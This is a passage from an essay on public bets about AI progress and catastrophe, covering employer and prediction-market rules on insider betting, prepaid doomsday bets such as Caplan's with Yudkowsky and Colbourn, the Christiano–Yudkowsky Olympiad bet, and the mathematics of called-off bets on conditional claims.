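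In May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million from bets on search trends (Grantham-Philips, 2026). He allegedly bet that the musician d4vd would be the most-searched person of the year when the market odds were near zero (Fortune, 2026). The charges carry a maximum of 50 years in prison. The court released him on a $2.25 million bond, and his lawyer declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). No verdict is known, and the alleged bets were not forecasts about AI.

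The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the US, filed a parallel complaint, according to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data* (2026). It had published a warning on 25 February. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains that a trade may break the law if the trader can influence the event, or if she has confidential information and breaches a duty of trust, such as her duty to her employer. The warning was about contracts on prediction markets, so it offers little guidance on a private bet between two named people.

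### What company rules leave open

*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (Semafor, March 2026) reported that few of more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses had explicit rules of their own on such trading. OpenAI was an exception and had recently updated its policy before it dismissed the employee. Google had no comment.

*Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (Haque, 2026) found that at least half of the largest US banks limited their employees' personal trades. *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (AppleInsider, 2026) reported similar limits at Apple in November. But a lawyer interviewed in Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* said that many employers still had no explicit policy in September.

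Companies may forbid some bets even without an explicit rule against betting. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) said that existing policies are often broad enough to forbid profiting from confidential information. The Google case seems to be an example. BCLP's *Should Your Company Policy Cover Prediction Markets?* (2026) notes that, according to the charges, the engineer had acknowledged that he understood the company's confidentiality and ethics policies.

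Explicit rules vary a lot in how much they forbid. Bloomberg Law describes the rule at Seagate, a data-storage company, and Reuters describes the rules at two banks. The last two columns below show how each rule, as reported, would apply to an employee who uses only public facts.

| Employer | What the rule forbids | Could she bet on US growth? | Could she bet on her employer's next product? |
|---|---|---|---|
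| OpenAI | Using confidential information for personal gain | Yes | Yes, but she may have to show that she used only public facts |
| Seagate | Speculative activities about Seagate | Yes | No |
| Goldman Sachs | Event contracts on financial markets and politics that could create a conflict of interest | Perhaps not on an exchange | Probably not on an exchange |
| Bank of America | Certain contracts on companies, the economy and financial services | Probably not on an exchange | Probably not on an exchange |

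OpenAI is the only AI laboratory in the table. The rule its spokesperson quoted wouldn't forbid a named bet for charity on public facts, because such a bet would involve neither confidential information nor personal gain. Other company policies might forbid it, but an employee could ask before betting.

Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind joined the growth bet less than three months after prosecutors charged the Google engineer, so the case didn't deter every lab employee from betting in public.

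### Why laboratory staff may still stay clear

The possible gain from a small bet is tiny compared with the value of a job. Suppose an employee is 70% sure of winning a $500 bet at even odds, which gives her an expected gain of $200. If losing her job would cost her $300,000, a 1 in 1,500 chance of dismissal would cancel that gain. She might read the rule correctly and still worry that a manager would read it differently.

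She would also find it hard to prove which facts she had used. If she bet that AI would pass a certain test, and the next month her laboratory released a model that passed it, people would suspect her of using inside information even if she had relied entirely on published scores.

Her willingness to bet could itself reveal a secret, as in the earlier example of the employee who offers a bet on an announcement. Competitors and investors could draw conclusions from it, so an employer has grounds to object even if she gives all the winnings to charity. Prediction markets once advertised such disclosures as a benefit. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Shayne Coplan, the head of Polymarket, praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". That incentive can make market forecasts more accurate, but the information belongs to the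 employer.

Staff may also be able to change the result. A researcher who had bet that AI would prove a certain theorem could persuade her colleagues to work on it. Since March 2026, Polymarket has forbidden bets by people who can influence an event, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). Bets on national economic growth are much safer, since no single researcher can affect it much and few laboratory secrets would reveal the result.

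Cautious employers may prefer to ban all trading because a total ban is easy to explain. The compliance chief at Kalshi, another prediction market, said that companies that can't see their employees' trades can only tell them "don't trade at all". He was promoting a service that lets employers watch those trades, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound crude. But an employee who knows that her company's lawyers favor a total ban may decide not to ask them about a $500 bet.

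These are good reasons for laboratory staff to refuse bets on their own models and on tests their colleagues might be trying to pass. Brundage bet against Marcus only after leaving OpenAI, which is consistent with these reasons, but one case isn't enough to show that his old job had been stopping him.

Employers' rules are a much weaker explanation of why AI researchers in general bet so rarely. Public bets were already rare before 2026, when most of the explicit rules appeared. Some employers had older bans on gambling. SBAM's *Gambling, Prediction Markets, and Employers* (2025) reports that roughly one in six staff handbooks an employment adviser reviewed still had one, but none of the employers the adviser asked objected to gambling itself. Most academics have no unreleased model to keep secret, so rules against trading on a company's secrets would give them no reason to refuse a bet.

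### Betting on deaths

Some bets are legal and break no employer's rule but still seem indecent. Sumner disliked betting mostly because of the aggravation, but many people object more strongly to making money from a disaster.

The best-known example is the Policy Analysis Market, which Robin Hanson helped design for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East, and DARPA hoped the prices would help it forecast them. The project's website gave the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of a possible bet. On 28 July 2003 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the plan as a market in terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had begun, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, soon resigned.

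Critics' main objections were that profiting from killings was repugnant and that terrorists might make money by betting on attacks they were planning. The second resembles the CFTC's warning about traders who can influence an event, though the consequences would be far worse.

The cancellation shows how quickly disgust can end a project that depends on public money. It is weaker evidence about private bets, because two researchers don't need a senator's approval. Most known bets on AI are also about harmless things such as exam grades, mathematics and economic growth. The wager between Grilo and Manheim on US unemployment is more likely to offend, since one of them will profit if millions of people lose their jobs, but it is still much less offensive than a bet on deaths.

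Unease about profiting from deaths is a more convincing reason for refusing to bet on the disasters that worry safety researchers most, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon. A doctor who expects a patient to die wouldn't bet on it with a colleague, and nobody could infer the patient's chances from her refusal. But she would tell the family what she expected and which test results would change her mind. A safety researcher can likewise publish a probability or say what evidence would change her mind without making money from a disaster, so good manners don't prevent her from being specific.

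Giving the winnings to charity removes some of the unease. If every payout from the Policy Analysis Market had gone to the Red Cross, terrorists would have had little reason to trade on their own plans. The senators would probably still have objected to a government website that let people bet on assassinations.

It may also matter which charity gets the money. Life insurance pays out when someone dies, but few people think it ghoulish, because the money usually goes to someone harmed by the death. Researchers could set up a bet on an AI disaster similarly, with the loser paying into a relief fund for the victims. The winner would gain only credit for her warning. But a researcher who would have given to that fund anyway loses almost nothing if she is wrong, so her bet is weaker evidence of what she believes.

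## Whether a belief in catastrophe can be bet on

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if she wins. Suppose a pessimist considers betting $100 at even odds that AI will kill everyone by 2030. She loses $100 if she is wrong, but if she is right, she and the person who owes her the money are both dead. She should refuse the bet at any odds, whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 99%, so nobody can infer what she believes from her refusal.

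A prepaid bet can solve this problem. The optimist gives the pessimist money now, and she repays it with a premium if the world survives. If the world ends, she has at least had the use of the money.

Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms on Econlib. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky or his heirs owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans still live on the surface of the Earth, so Caplan would win even if a catastrophe killed 99% of people, though he might have trouble collecting the money. He would also win if someone used an AI to destroy the world on purpose. Caplan said he would gladly have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect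 if the world ended.

### A loan that doomsday cancels

Let p be the pessimist's probability that AI will end the world by the deadline, and let r be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which she values money now over money later. She receives $100 and has a 1 − p chance of repaying $200 after 13 years. She gains on average if

100 > 200(1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³, which means p > 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

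A pessimist whose interest rate is zero should take Yudkowsky's side only if she puts the chance of doom above 50%. At a 2% rate the threshold is 35%, and at just under 5.5% it is zero. Someone who would happily borrow at 6% after inflation should take his side even if she is certain that the world will survive. Nobody can therefore work out a pessimist's belief from this bet without knowing her interest rate.

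Caplan understood this and described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without betting against Yudkowsky. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but far more likely than doomsday.

Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world, though he was willing to accept it as a way for two prominent people to go on record. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank for 13 years at a real rate of i, he would owe $100(1 + i)¹³ if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. He owes Caplan $200 under the same conditions, so the choice between the two loans depends on i, not on p. A bank loan at 6%, with inflation at 2%, would cost him about $165 in 2017 money, so the bank would be cheaper however likely he thought doom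 was. The bet is good evidence of a pessimist's beliefs only if she can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

Yudkowsky also warned readers not to take the bet too seriously. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Because Caplan kept winning his own bets, Yudkowsky asked him to bet on the survival of the world, hoping to exploit both men's records. He stressed that the idea did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but allowed that readers might draw something from the joke, since survival until 2030 had seemed to him the most he could reasonably ask for.

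The bet shows just as little about Caplan's beliefs. At a real rate of 2%, his side is profitable for anyone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 below 35%. That would include most people who describe themselves as worried about AI.

### Colbourn's two bets

Nobody else took Caplan's offer for nine years. Caplan (2026) then announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn had accepted. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030.

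Colbourn had already made a much larger bet in 2024. Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation.

All three bets double the optimist's money, but Colbourn's run for less than a third as long as Yudkowsky's. This makes them much less sensitive to the interest rate. The table shows how likely the pessimist must think doom is in order to break even:

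| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky and Caplan, 13 years | Colbourn and Caplan, about 4 years | Colbourn and Grilo, about 3⅔ years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% | 40% |
| 10% | Any belief will do | 27% | 29% |

Colbourn's statements fit these figures. He thought AGI was at most five years away and would probably be fatal, and he saw about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay Grilo. Grilo thought the risk of extinction was about one in ten million a year. Their beliefs were so far apart that they could have agreed on almost any premium.

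Caplan said he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy her last years, which he thought anyone who took the danger seriously would obviously do. The argument works against someone nearly certain of an early end. If she borrows a dollar for four years at 10% after inflation, she owes $1.46 if the world survives. With a 90% chance of doom, her expected repayment is only 15 cents. But with a 30% chance, it is $1.02, and she has a 70% chance of spending the rest of her life poorer. Even a terrifying 30% chance of extinction within four years would therefore give her no clear reason to borrow. Caplan also assumes that she wants to enjoy herself, but she may want to stop the disaster instead.

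Prepaid bets are also a poor test of moderate beliefs. At a real interest rate of 2%, the repayment on a perfectly safe $100 loan is $108.24 after four years. For someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction in that time, the fair repayment in a prepaid bet is $108.24 / 0.95, or $113.94. Her belief adds less than $6, which ordinary uncertainty about interest rates or repayment would hide. These bets can therefore test the few people who expect extinction soon, but they are almost useless for the typical survey respondent, whose 5% estimate covers a much longer period.

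### Spending the money in time

One commenter on Grilo's announcement wrote that no beliefs could make the bet rational for Colbourn. If he had to set aside €20,000 to be sure of repaying Grilo, he would have done better to give €10,000 of his own money to PauseAI and keep the rest. A pessimist gains from a prepaid bet only if it lets her spend money before the catastrophe that she couldn't have spent otherwise, so she gains less if she has to set money aside to guarantee repayment. Another commenter credited Yudkowsky with the point that locking up the repayment leaves no obvious financial gain.

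Colbourn gave several reasons for betting anyway. Banks had refused him a mortgage because they looked at his small, irregular income and ignored his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but he feared the rate would rise or he would lose his collateral in a crash. He expected his investments to more than double if the world survived, and he thought money would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than at the end of 2027. Above all, he wanted to show that he was serious and to make others take the danger seriously.

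The last reason probably explains the terms best, since doubling in three and two-thirds years amounts to about 21% a year after inflation. But someone willing to pay for publicity might accept the bet even if he expected to lose money on it. A commenter complained that bets like this, made largely to promote a cause, make it harder to tell from bets what people believe. That complaint is fair, though Colbourn stated his motive openly, so readers can at least allow for it.

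Paying first doesn't solve the reputation problem. If a pessimist is right about extinction, nobody will be left to give her credit. The gain g in the earlier model is therefore zero, and she needs to be 100% sure of winning before the bet can help her standing. If she is wrong, everyone can remind her of it. Only the attention she receives at the start can make up for this. Colbourn wanted that attention, but a researcher who already has a good job and a worried employer may not.

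One LessWrong user who expected AI to transform the world soon gave a different reason for declining to bet. Money mattered little to this user's research, and an ordinary loan offered better terms. The user would have preferred to bet reputation or labour. For labour, the optimist could work on safety for a month now in exchange for two months of the pessimist's work later, but reputation is harder to hand over in advance.

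### Whether the pessimist will repay

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist for years. If d is the chance that Yudkowsky fails to pay although the world has survived, Caplan gains on average only if

200(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 + r)¹³ > 100.

Doubts about repayment and doubts about survival have the same effect on the result. With a real interest rate of 2% and no fear of doom, Caplan could tolerate a 35% risk of default. An optimist who turns down a prepaid bet may therefore be quite sure that the world will survive but less sure that the borrower will repay.

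One of Caplan's readers thought the biggest risk was that the two men or their estates would forget the bet or not bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was connected to his beliefs about AI. The suspicion is reasonable because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save, and if she thinks spending could prevent it, she has a strong reason to spend everything. A possible bettor on Grilo's page said this made him wary of such bets. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was perhaps 60% doomed, and that a willingness to use up what others depend on, for the sake of short-term gain, had created the danger.

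Grilo allowed for the risk in his calculations. He expected to earn 5% a year after inflation by investing the money, so the bet had to return about 1.2 times his stake to match that. Since Colbourn had promised twice the stake, Grilo needed to receive 60% of the debt on average, and he expected to receive about 90%.

Larger bets need better security. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house if he lost. The house would make sensible collateral because he couldn't easily spend it before the predicted catastrophe. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on it probably wouldn't be enforceable. Putting money in escrow would tie it up, and automatic contracts in cryptocurrency need collateral worth much more than the debt. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the stakes.

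Several people offered to bet against Colbourn, one of them for as much as six figures, but he said the difficult part was guaranteeing repayment. He would also have preferred an opponent who thought the whole danger was nonsense, because a bet with someone who shared many of his worries would impress fewer people.

### The search for an earlier test

The winner can collect normally if the two sides bet on something that will be settled before the disputed catastrophe. This kind of forecast, called an intermediate prediction, is useful only if the two sides disagree about it.

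Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, tried to find one in late 2021. Both expected AI to become enormously powerful, but Christiano expected it to improve gradually, in ways that people could measure. Yudkowsky thought that above some level of ability "things go whooosh", as they had when humans left the other hominids behind.

Even a disagreement this large can be hard to bet on, because both sides may expect the same events until the catastrophe. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a dam will burst when the water reaches a level it has never reached before. Both expect dry ground until then, so a year of dry ground favours neither of them. Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew one day although earlier machines had not. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the first flight had little immediate effect on travel.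 She explained that Christiano expects smooth progress in quantities that many people are working to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile.

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky found it hard to choose a bet in a discussion they published as a transcript. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano, who was frustrated by this and offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky predicted that the two of them would look up the same trend, expect it to continue and accuse each other of borrowing the forecast, and that they would then "fail to bet".

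Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky bet on a basket of AI performance tests, predicting that scores on more than a certain number of them would improve faster than their trends implied over the next two or three years. He agreed in principle but worried about how to define a break in a trend. He also expected published scores to stay on trend because developers work to raise them, even if the scores stopped measuring anything important. He trusted people's impressions of a system's intelligence more, but it would be hard to write the terms of a bet on those.

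Yudkowsky wanted to start from the final days before AGI and work backwards. He named some observations that would make the world look more like Christiano's version. Spending of $50 billion on a single model would count slightly in Christiano's favour, and $10 trillion would count heavily. So would salaries of $20 million a year for fairly good ordinary programmers. These concessions had no deadlines, and Yudkowsky admitted that they gave only Christiano a way to win.

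Christiano suggested looking for sudden jumps. He would be surprised if a clever new idea improved AI by more than a fourfold increase in computing power would. Christiano and colleagues agreed that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had improved machine translation by more than that in 2017. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size, while Christiano expected them to become rarer as more people worked on each problem. Christiano also expected it to be hard to judge who was right, because Yudkowsky would point to some new ability that nobody had been measuring, and Christiano would answer that it wasn't yet valuable enough for anyone to have tried hard to develop it.

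They also considered betting on whether a machine would prove the Riemann Hypothesis before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Christiano gave this a one-in-three chance and guessed that Yudkowsky might say more than 90%. Yudkowsky wasn't ready to bet at even 80%. He said he was mostly confident that such growth wouldn't come before the end of the world, and much less confident that a machine would prove the hypothesis at all.

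Alpöge and Claude's proof came in November 2026, when the world economy was growing at far below 7%. If the two men had bet on the question, with Yudkowsky at 80%, the result would have favoured his view by 0.80 / 0.33, or about 2.4 to 1. They might also have argued about whether the proof counted as a machine's when a mathematician had guided it.

Yudkowsky reacted gravely to the proof. In the 2021 conversation, he had suggested such a proof as a sign that impressive abilities would come before rapid growth, as he expected and Christiano perhaps didn't. But he had also warned that current methods might prove the hypothesis while AGI was still a long way off. By that earlier standard, the proof is better evidence about the order of events than about how close catastrophe is.

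### The Olympiad bet

They did settle on one prediction, about whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems over two days. The Metaculus forecast was then about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this too low and estimated the chance at twice that.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad at 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking through ten years of contest papers and finding that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Neither man staked money, but Christiano recorded his own estimate for gold as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.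 In the comments he said that, after emailing Yudkowsky, he was treating the second figure as exactly 16%.

Both thought a gold medal unlikely, so "winning" meant having been less wrong about an event that surprised them both. The likelihood ratio for success was

0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

Now that an AI has won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men's views equally would give Yudkowsky's a probability of 67%. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the observer would have given Christiano's view only 52%. Christiano described the possible rewards as one "bit of epistemic credit" for Yudkowsky and about an eighth of a bit for himself, where one bit doubles the odds.

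Even 67% is probably too high. It would be justified only if each man's number followed from his larger theory of AI, but both had thought about the Olympiad for only a few hours. One reader suggested increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5% instead of doubling it. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

He was unusually precise about his own beliefs. A gold medal, he wrote, might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are proper update conditions, and they fit his other figures well. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds. Since he gave the medal only an 8% chance, its absence should have lowered his 25% to

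(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 23.7%.

He could therefore have gone four years without a gold medal and hardly changed his mind, which is correct if he expected none.

In July 2025 he had to write much fuller rules. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that the AI had to exist before the contest, submit one proof for each problem and finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. It would receive no partial credit, and a company couldn't run a hundred systems and report the best one. He also had to deal with an ambiguity in the original exchange, because an AI that solved the 2025 problems in December would have met the "end of 2025" deadline but missed the contest.

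The rules soon mattered less than he had feared. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems, exactly enough for gold. The president of the IMO confirmed Google DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had hired three former medallists to grade its system's answers. A reader of Christiano's original post later wrote that the Manifold market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

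Luck helped the AI systems win their medals. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the coach of the US team rated five of the problems easy or medium and the sixth extremely hard. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems at or below that level. Christiano had worried about this from the start, because an AI would have several chances to get an easy exam. Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed better reliability but no clearly new ability, since earlier systems could nearly solve such problems.

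That conclusion is reasonable for someone comparing July 2025 with the spring of that year. But the bet was made in 2021, when solving even the easier problems reliably would have been astonishing. Christiano wrote shortly before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also noted that his estimate had risen within a week in 2021, without any progress in AI, because he had looked at the problems. So some of the gap between the two men's figures came from how they judged the difficulty of Olympiad problems.

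Neither system solved the sixth problem. Christiano had been most confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problems, and in 2025 it still failed, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for that question. The medal was also only a weak test of their real dispute. Christiano had said in advance that they would learn little from it about whether progress is continuous where many people are competing. By the time the result came in, one reader had lost track of which theories the disagreement was supposed to test.

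### Views that make few early predictions

The failed search for a bet led a critic on LessWrong to complain that Yudkowsky's theory either predicted nothing unusual in the near future or made only general claims that were hard to bet on. The critic saw no reason to trust the theory about the end of the world if it yielded no predictions for the next year. He gave Christiano credit for being so ready to bet, but gave Yudkowsky none for spending hours trying to find terms.

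A defender replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Someone who understood physics long before space flight could have predicted that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, without knowing what rockets would be able to do in five years' time. That person would have been right but would have had no early bets to offer, and the same may be true of someone who predicts a catastrophe.

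The reply is correct on its narrow point, but it also limits what Yudkowsky can claim. If two views give the same probability to everything that happens before the end, no early event can support one over the other. Yudkowsky then couldn't treat each new breakthrough as evidence against Christiano's view, and observers would have to judge the two theories by the arguments and the evidence already available. Similarly, the engineer can show people cracks or calculations, but nobody should believe him merely because his prediction is consistent with the ground being dry so far.

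Christiano said that if he and Yudkowsky agreed about all the near-term facts and differed only about AGI, that was "fine and symmetrical". But Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that experience had already refuted Christiano's way of thinking. This was a fair demand, because anyone who says that a method fails in practice should be able to name a case in which it will fail next. Yudkowsky accepted part of this and tried to put his charge more mildly, saying that when he tried to use Christiano's method himself, it seemed to do badly.

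A belief that the future is hard to predict can also be tested. The defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had been willing to bet against a whole list of Christiano's predictions. Suppose Christiano made ten independent predictions at 90% and Yudkowsky gave each of them 75%. If all ten came true, the results would favour Christiano by

(0.90 / 0.75)¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 to 1.

If only seven of the predictions came true, the results would favour Yudkowsky by about 4.4 to 1. He could win without a detailed forecast of his own if he had good reason to believe Christiano was overconfident. It was reasonable for the critic to want an actual proposal with scoring rules, because an offer to bet against a list of predictions means little before the list is written.

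A belief in catastrophe is therefore a good reason to turn down an ordinary bet on extinction, and often a prepaid one, but a poor reason to refuse bets on the next few years. Yudkowsky's theory implied little about mathematics contests, but he still thought 8% was too low, which was enough to make a checkable prediction.

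## Whether conditional claims can be given terms both sides accept

Many of the most important claims about AI are conditional, meaning they concern what will happen if something else happens first. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put one in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is an AI far more capable than people. Safety researchers often warn that disaster will follow unless companies adopt certain safeguards.

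Forecasts of AGI can be conditional too. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By AGI he means AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In a footnote, he makes these forecasts conditional on there being no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research.

The terms of an ordinary bet leave out such assumptions. If Alexander bet that AGI would arrive by 2034, and the United States and China paused AI research in 2028, he would probably lose, even though he never predicted what would happen under a pause.

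### How a called-off bet works

A called-off bet solves this problem by returning both stakes if the condition is never met. Suppose a researcher thinks that if any company releases a certain kind of model without safeguards by 2030, someone will use it in a major attack within a year. Call the release C and the attack E. She stakes a dollars on the attack and her opponent stakes b dollars against it.

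| What happens | Her gain or loss |
|---|---:|
| Release, then an attack | +b |
| Release, no attack | −a |
| No release | 0 |

She breaks even on average when

P(C and E) × b = P(C and not E) × a, which gives a / (a + b) = P(C and E) / P(C).

The right-hand side is the definition of the probability of E given C, so the implied probability of a called-off bet is that conditional probability.

For example, suppose she puts the chance of a release at 20% and the chance of an attack after a release at 75%. A fair bet for her risks $750 to win $250. She has a 15% chance of winning $250 and a 5% chance of losing $750, so on average she breaks even. An opponent who thinks a release is 90% likely, but an attack after a release only 50% likely, should be happy to take the other side, so the two don't need to agree on how likely a release is.

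She could build the same bet from two ordinary contracts on a prediction market. She would buy one that pays $1 if there is both a release and an attack, and sell three-quarters of one that pays $1 if there is a release. If prices match her estimates, she pays 15 cents for the first and receives 0.75 × 20 = 15 cents for the second, so the position costs her nothing up front. If there is no release, neither contract pays out. If there is a release but no attack, she pays 75 cents. If there is an attack too, she collects $1, pays 75 cents and keeps 25.

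The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would make a very poor called-off bet. If nobody builds the AI, both sides get their money back, and if someone builds it and everyone dies, nobody can collect, so only the optimist can win money. The optimist could pay first, as in a prepaid bet, but the pessimist would have to return the money if nobody had built such an AI by the deadline, and they would have to agree on whether anyone had.

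### Money tied up for nothing

Waiting for an unlikely condition can cost more than the bet is worth. Suppose two people each put $1,000 into an account that pays no interest, at even odds, on what will happen if a certain law passes within five years. One of them is 70% sure she would win if the law passed, so she would gain $400 on average if it did. If the law has a 10% chance of passing, her expected gain is $40. She could earn $276 by investing the money at 5% a year instead, so the bet is worth making only if the law is at least 69% likely to pass.

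People who trust each other can avoid this cost by keeping their money until someone wins. They still have to negotiate the terms, and they will probably gain nothing from doing so.

Adding more conditions makes the problem worse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes vastly more capable within about a year. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* round-up of reactions to it, the group explained why its median forecast was later than the dates in its story. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance, none of them would be likely enough to belong in the scenario. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

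1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

If the parties agreed to call off a bet after any of those events, it would go ahead only 34% of the time. Each exception protects a forecaster from losing unfairly, but also makes it less likely that anyone will learn whether she was right.

### Whether the 2026 pauses count

People can also disagree about whether a condition was met, as they might with the AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts, which were conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

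These pauses broke the project's condition if it is read literally, because both companies could have gone faster. They didn't break Alexander's, because he excluded only an international pause. Alexander mostly defers to the project's current forecasts, so with two bets on nearly the same prediction, a delay of a few weeks could have called off one and left the other running.

A forecaster about to lose has a reason to call a two-week pause a slowdown, and her opponent has a reason to say it made no difference. They could avoid the argument by setting a threshold, such as six months without any large training run at the three biggest companies. They could also add the length of any pause to the deadline, so a two-week pause would move it from 31 December 2029 to 14 January 2030.

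If AI development pauses during a bet, extending the deadline is usually better than cancelling the bet, since a short delay is a poor reason to lose a test of a long forecast. But the terms would still have to cover a pause at one company while its rivals continue, and nobody can write a reliable rule for pauses that companies keep secret.

### When a correlation passes for a cause

The odds on a called-off bet may also reflect a different probability from the one people care about. Alexander estimates that if the US government decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, the talks would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed one. He says he is imagining the government changing its mind by magic. In practice, a frightening accident would be more likely to change its mind, and would probably make China more willing to agree too. A called-off bet on the talks would go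 ahead mostly in futures with such an accident, so its fair odds should imply a probability above 15%.

The same problem affects bets on whether a pause would make people safer. Alexander estimates a 20% chance of a catastrophe he calls "doom" and a 40% chance of a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. He considered lowering his estimate of doom to about 12% to account for a possible pause, but kept it at 20%, partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger. He also thought pauses were more likely in futures that were going to be safer anyway, because progress is slower or there are more warnings.

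A simple example shows how misleading this can be. The numbers in the table are invented, but they are consistent with Alexander's two totals:

| | Safer futures | More dangerous futures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all futures | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe, with or without a pause | 5% | 35% |

Suppose a pause has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. Overall, there is a 40% chance of a pause and a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the chance of catastrophe is 12.5% in futures with a pause and 25% in futures without one. Fair called-off bets would therefore make it look as if a pause halved the danger.

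Bettors could measure a safeguard's real effect if someone chose at random where to apply it. A company might, for example, switch on a new chatbot filter for a randomly chosen half of its customers. Governments won't decide at random whether to pause AI research, so bets that are called off if no pause happens can show what people expect to happen after a pause, but not how much of it they think the pause would cause.

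### Warnings that people heed

When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm. Engineers spent years repairing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

Safety researchers have a good reason to refuse ordinary bets on disasters they are trying to prevent, because they become more likely to lose if they persuade companies to act. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that disaster will follow if companies do nothing, but thinks there is a 50% chance that they will adopt safeguards, which would work perfectly. She then puts the overall chance of disaster at 45%, so she should refuse an even bet that it will happen, despite her strong opinion.

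A called-off bet would return her money if companies adopted the safeguards, but it wouldn't give her any credit. In the earlier model of reputation, she gains nothing when people listen to her, but she still suffers the full loss if they ignore her and nothing happens.

Observers can make the opposite mistake if they forget that anyone acted. Suppose the chance of disaster is 80% if the danger is real and nobody acts, 5% if it is real and people adopt safeguards, and 1% if it is imaginary. Someone who starts with a 50% belief in the danger should update as follows when no disaster happens:

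| What people did | New belief that the danger was real |
|---|---:|
| Adopted safeguards | 49% |
| Did nothing | 17% |

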